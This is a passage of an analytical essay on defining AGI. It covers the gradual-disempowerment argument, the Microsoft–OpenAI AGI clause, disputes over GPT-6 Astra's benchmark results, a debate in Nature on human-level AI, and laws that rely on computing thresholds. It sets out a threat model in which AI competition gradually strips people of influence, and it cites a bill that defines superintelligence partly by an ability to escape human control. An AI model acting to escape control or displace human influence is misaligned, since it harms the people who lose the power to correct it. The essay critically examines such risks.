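2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
3. AI will become a more competitive alternative to people in almost all social roles, and organisations that insist on using people will lose out to those that don't.
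4. As institutions come to depend less on people, people lose both kinds of influence.
5. Losses in one area lead to losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can spend the money on influencing laws.
6. In the end, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and they can't reverse this.

Taxation illustrates the second premise. A state that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if the state relied on taxes from AI companies' profits instead. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 per cent of US economic output pays for labour and that consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of output, so much of the economy now depends on people's work and on what they choose to buy.

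Competition from AI could disempower people in relative or absolute terms. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through investments or a state income, but have less and less say in how the economy is run. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford necessities, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Comparative advantage would be little help in the second case, because someone who can still earn €0.50 an hour has to buy food grown on land that a data centre's owner also wants.

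Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection that earlier technologies also replaced workers and left most people better off. They say those machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to more complex work. AI could compete for the complex work too. This is a good answer only if the third premise is true. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted AI progress as an assumption they share.

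The second premise is open to doubt as well. Many states look after pensioners, whose work they no longer need. That example may not carry over, because pensioners have votes, savings and working children, and the economy still depends on workers. Kulveit and colleagues say the importance of being needed is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society that didn't need its people. This is true, but it also means nobody has measured how much influence people would keep if they were no longer needed.

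People might also notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would be hard, because people would use the state and culture to protect their economic position, and both would be under pressure at the same time. This explains why resistance could fail but doesn't show that it would. Voters lose most of their influence only towards the end of the process, so they could get laws passed well before then.

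The word "almost" in the third premise deserves more attention, because people could keep a good deal of power while doing a very small share of the work, provided that the work was essential and they acted together. If a port automated everything except its cranes, for example, a few dozen crane drivers could still bring it to a halt. The argument therefore depends on AI being competitive in the roles that institutions can't do without, and counting tasks or jobs won't show when that has happened.

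### How broad the competition has to be

The arguments in this section need very different amounts of competitiveness:

| Harm | Where AI must be competitive | How well defined |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer openings for beginners | The standardised tasks of some occupations | Well, given wages and the cost of mistakes |
| Cheap mass propaganda | One task, and not necessarily at expert level | Well for a conversation, poorly for a society |
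| A general fall in wages | Most jobs, with plentiful machine time | Fairly well, but nobody has the data |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nearly all essential social roles | Poorly |

The definition works best for the first two because it is clear who is buying and what they want. An insurer, for example, can put a price on a wrongly processed form. It is much harder to say what "at least as good" would mean for a judge, a member of parliament or a friend. Litigants may want a correct verdict, or they may want another citizen to hear their case. If part of what they want is a human judge, no machine can be competitive, however accurate its verdicts.

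Kulveit and colleagues include companionship among the roles AI could take over. Researchers could measure whether AI was winning that competition, without deciding what makes a good friend, by counting how often people choose a chatbot when they could have had human company. But people don't always choose what is good for them, and in most public roles the person affected isn't the one who chooses. For example, a minister may replace the officials who hear asylum claims with software because it is cheaper, and the applicants have no say.

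## Deciding whether human level has been reached

An employer can replace people with software simply because he prefers it, without deciding whether it is human-level. Between 2019 and 2026, by contrast, Microsoft and OpenAI's contract meant that somebody might one day have to decide whether AGI existed, and billions of dollars depended on the answer.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The licence would exclude anything that counted as AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, according to a company page that Fortune (2024) quotes.

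The contract became public during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Its definition of AGI is nearly the same as the Charter's, according to techyes.pages.dev's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), so it has the same gaps. These gaps matter more in a contract than in a mission statement, especially when one party benefits if AGI is declared and its own board makes that decision. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

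The two companies later seem to have agreed on a more concrete test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a news report about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under it, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

The ability to generate profits is a strange definition of intelligence. A program that only chose advertisements could meet it, while a machine as able as any human at everything might fail if competitors sold equally good machines at cost. The definition does make sense as a contract term, because Microsoft wanted to keep its rights until its investment could pay off, and the test roughly measures whether it could. Its weak point is the phrase "ability to generate", because accountants can only check profits that a company has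 already made.

In October 2025 the companies took the final decision away from OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later, Microsoft (2026) announced terms that don't mention AGI:

| | Terms of 28 October 2025 | Terms of 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to OpenAI's models and products | To 2032, even after AGI, but exclusive only until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
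| OpenAI's sales through other cloud providers | Restricted until AGI | Allowed for all products |
| Access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | To 2030, up to a fixed total |

The last row shows how much a verdict could have cost. OpenAI paid Microsoft about 20 per cent of its revenue, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. For every $10 billion of OpenAI's annual revenue, the panel's decision would have been worth about $2 billion.

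A panel of outside judges is less likely to favour either party, but its members still need to know what they are judging. The October announcement neither defined AGI nor named the panel's members. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but again did not give the definition (OpenAI, 2026).

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. The clause was still in force, yet the joint statement a few months later described the revenue share as unchanged. Evidently neither company took "AGI" in conversation to mean what it meant in the contract. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, used a third standard. According to Reuters, he dismissed declarations of AGI as benchmark hacking and said the real test would be growth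 of 10 per cent in the world economy.

Reuters compares the AGI clause with early catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer after a disaster. Vague terms in one such bond led to a five-year legal fight over a hurricane in 2008, and newer bonds often use a simpler trigger, such as the wind speed at a named place. In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the triggering event with a date and a cap. The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone.

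AGI may still matter in another contract. In February 2026, Amazon promised OpenAI a further $35 billion. Either of two events can oblige it to pay, and one is a milestone blacked out in the public filing. Some reporters guessed that the milestone was AGI. GeekWire takes Altman's remark that OpenAI is "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached" as a sign that it isn't. The remark doesn't settle the matter, because Amazon's milestone would trigger a payment rather than stop a deal.

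The court that heard Musk's case also avoided the question. The Information reports that the judge barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail, because the issue was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

By the time OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, could use the term AGI without affecting the company's payments to Microsoft. At a press briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that its era had begun, and finished with "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

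Only days earlier, Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Both men could be right, since a system could satisfy every reasonable definition of a badly defined term. But Brockman didn't go through the definitions. He predicted that people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. That is largely a prediction about how people will use a word, and no test of Astra could refute it.

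Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). This can be tested, and finding such a failure might take an afternoon. The failure would be strong evidence that Astra isn't AGI if AGI has to match all human cognitive abilities, which is the standard Walsh had in mind, but very weak evidence if AGI only has to outperform people at most paid work.

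Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that she did not believe Astra was AGI, because there was no definition stable enough to judge it by. The lack of a stable definition is a good reason to withhold judgement, but not to conclude that Astra falls short, since that conclusion also requires a definition.

ARC Prize was in a stronger position because it had said when it released ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. Live Science quotes its president saying the same after Astra nearly reached the maximum score in one of its two harnesses, so nobody could fairly accuse him of changing the standard after seeing the result.

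Other disputes about Astra were over facts. OpenAI changed several published results around the launch, and two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed this to rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to get the highest score. The change in the ARC-AGI-3 score, from 98.6 per cent in a draft for journalists to 99.9 per cent on the live site, has a more innocent explanation. Both figures are ARC Prize's own results, for two levels of reasoning effort, though OpenAI still chose the higher one. The changes to the published rate at which Astra invents facts are harder to explain, because OpenAI lowered it from 4.2 to 2.0 per cent and then changed it back.

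The evidence most relevant to OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work, got less attention. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations used by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. This makes it harder to present Astra as the model that reached AGI under that definition. But the ranking compares models with one another, so it doesn't show whether either outperforms people.

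Better measurements would not have ended the argument. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, interviewed three people who have thought about AGI for years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates generality from level of ability, so he thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general though not very good. Joscha Bach expects a truly intelligent system to learn from far less text than a person reads. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and says he could do everything it does, only more slowly, but that it lacks a creative spark. His experience would be evidence for AGI if the definition only required matching people, but he counts it as evidence against because he requires more than that.

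### The case that human level is already here

The most careful argument that AI has reached human level appeared in *Nature* seven months before Astra. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary but think clear cases are enough, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

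Chen and colleagues mainly argue that machines should, in fairness, be judged as people judge one another, by conversation and by how they solve problems. Nobody expects a person to know everything, master every field or make revolutionary discoveries before calling her generally intelligent. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they arrange the evidence in three levels: adequate conversation, expert work such as winning an olympiad gold medal, and revolutionary science. They say that the best language models have reached the first two and that few people ever reach the third.

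This avoids setting a standard that no human meets. But it relies heavily on the opening definition, which Chen and colleagues don't stick to. Some critics say general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues reply that this is a bias towards humans, since people would call a disembodied alien intelligent. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, rightly objects that their definition is about what humans can do, which includes controlling their movements. They could repair the definition by limiting it to tasks that people can do through text, but then they would have shown something narrower than the title of their article suggests.

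The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a different objection in the same discussion. A vast table of stored answers could in principle pass any written test, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. When a person answers well in conversation, part of our evidence that she is intelligent is our knowledge that she is human and isn't reading from such a table. The same answers from a machine are therefore weaker evidence of intelligence, as with the bar exam. This objection weakens the claim that equal behaviour deserves an equal verdict, but it matters less for a claim about risk, since such a table could still be dangerous.

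In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) takes this objection further. He argues that engineers know language models work by predicting the next piece of text, and that this explains the models' behaviour without any need for intelligence. On his view, establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. But no machine that works as designed could pass this test, and by the same reasoning, people would no longer count as intelligent if biologists completely explained the human brain. Engineers can also know what a model learned to predict without knowing how it makes those predictions. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the original article, told Erika Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

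The two sides mostly agree about what the models do. Both know, for instance, that a model needs far more text than a child to learn a language. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach her level plays as well as one who reached it in one, while Bach would say that the slower learner is less intelligent. More testing can't settle this disagreement. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the article, sensibly answers the article's title question with yes in one sense and no in another.

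### Laws and a campaign

Legislators have mostly avoided the argument over whether AI has reached human level. The main laws on advanced AI don't rely on "human-level intelligence," which Majumdar calls a sociological comparison that can't serve as a definition.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Regulators can apply this standard without agreeing on what people can do, but it compares models with each other rather than measuring how dangerous they are. If every model were harmless, the best would still qualify, and a dangerous model could drop below the standard in a few years because others had improved. The Act therefore adds a simpler test, presuming that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic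 operations.

California's frontier AI law of 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, which doesn't refer to human ability. California's law does compare models with people in its definition of a catastrophic risk, which includes the risk that a model gives "expert-level assistance" in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. That comparison concerns one activity, and the law ties it to more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

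Campaigners have kept the broad comparison with humans but made it more exact. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 letter, organised a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Unlike "human-competitive", this definition specifies both which people AI is compared with and the range of tasks.

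Outperforming everybody is a precise enough standard for a warning, but a ban based on it would come too late, because a laboratory can't find out whether a system meets the standard until the system is built.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, sets a lower standard for superintelligence. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that matches or exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks, works autonomously for long periods, and may be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. Other people call roughly this level of ability AGI. Two voters could therefore both support a ban on superintelligence but disagree about whether it covers a particular machine.

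| | What the test compares or counts | Who decides | Can a developer know before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The model and the most advanced models, or operations in training | The European Commission, after the developer's notice or on its own initiative | Yes, for operations |
| California and New York | Operations in training | The developer counts, and the state can sue | Yes |
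| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | The system and people, in most domains or tasks | The Department of Energy would run the evaluations | No |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | The system and all humans, at essentially all cognitive tasks | Nobody named | No |

### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

The October 2025 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft used the same device as these laws. If Microsoft built its own AGI from OpenAI's technology before anyone had declared AGI, computing thresholds would apply to its models. A developer can estimate the number of operations in advance:

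operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on about 15.6 trillion tokens (the chunks of text it learns from). That comes to 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

The number of training operations is a reasonable guide to general ability among models built at about the same time, but it becomes less reliable as methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years and 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three. Within three years, a model could have the same ability, and be just as dangerous, with too little training to reach either threshold.

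The number of operations used in training also leaves out what happens afterwards. For example, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness depended heavily on how much reasoning it did. Specialised models can also do harm with very little computing. The drug-design model that suggested new biochemical weapons in 2022 was tiny by these standards.

Catastrophe bonds have the same weakness. A slow storm can flood a town while the wind stays below the agreed speed, and the bond pays nothing. Investors accept this because the alternative is years in court. A computing threshold is much easier to defend if it is used only to decide which developers must test for dangers and report what they find than if it is treated as a finding that every model below it is safe. When a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork, but a dangerous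 model below it may get no outside scrutiny at all.

A fixed threshold also needs regular updating. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament, and California's technology department must review that state's definitions every year from 2027. Raising the threshold would exempt developers whose models have become ordinary, but it would not extend the law to smaller models that have become as capable as those it originally covered.
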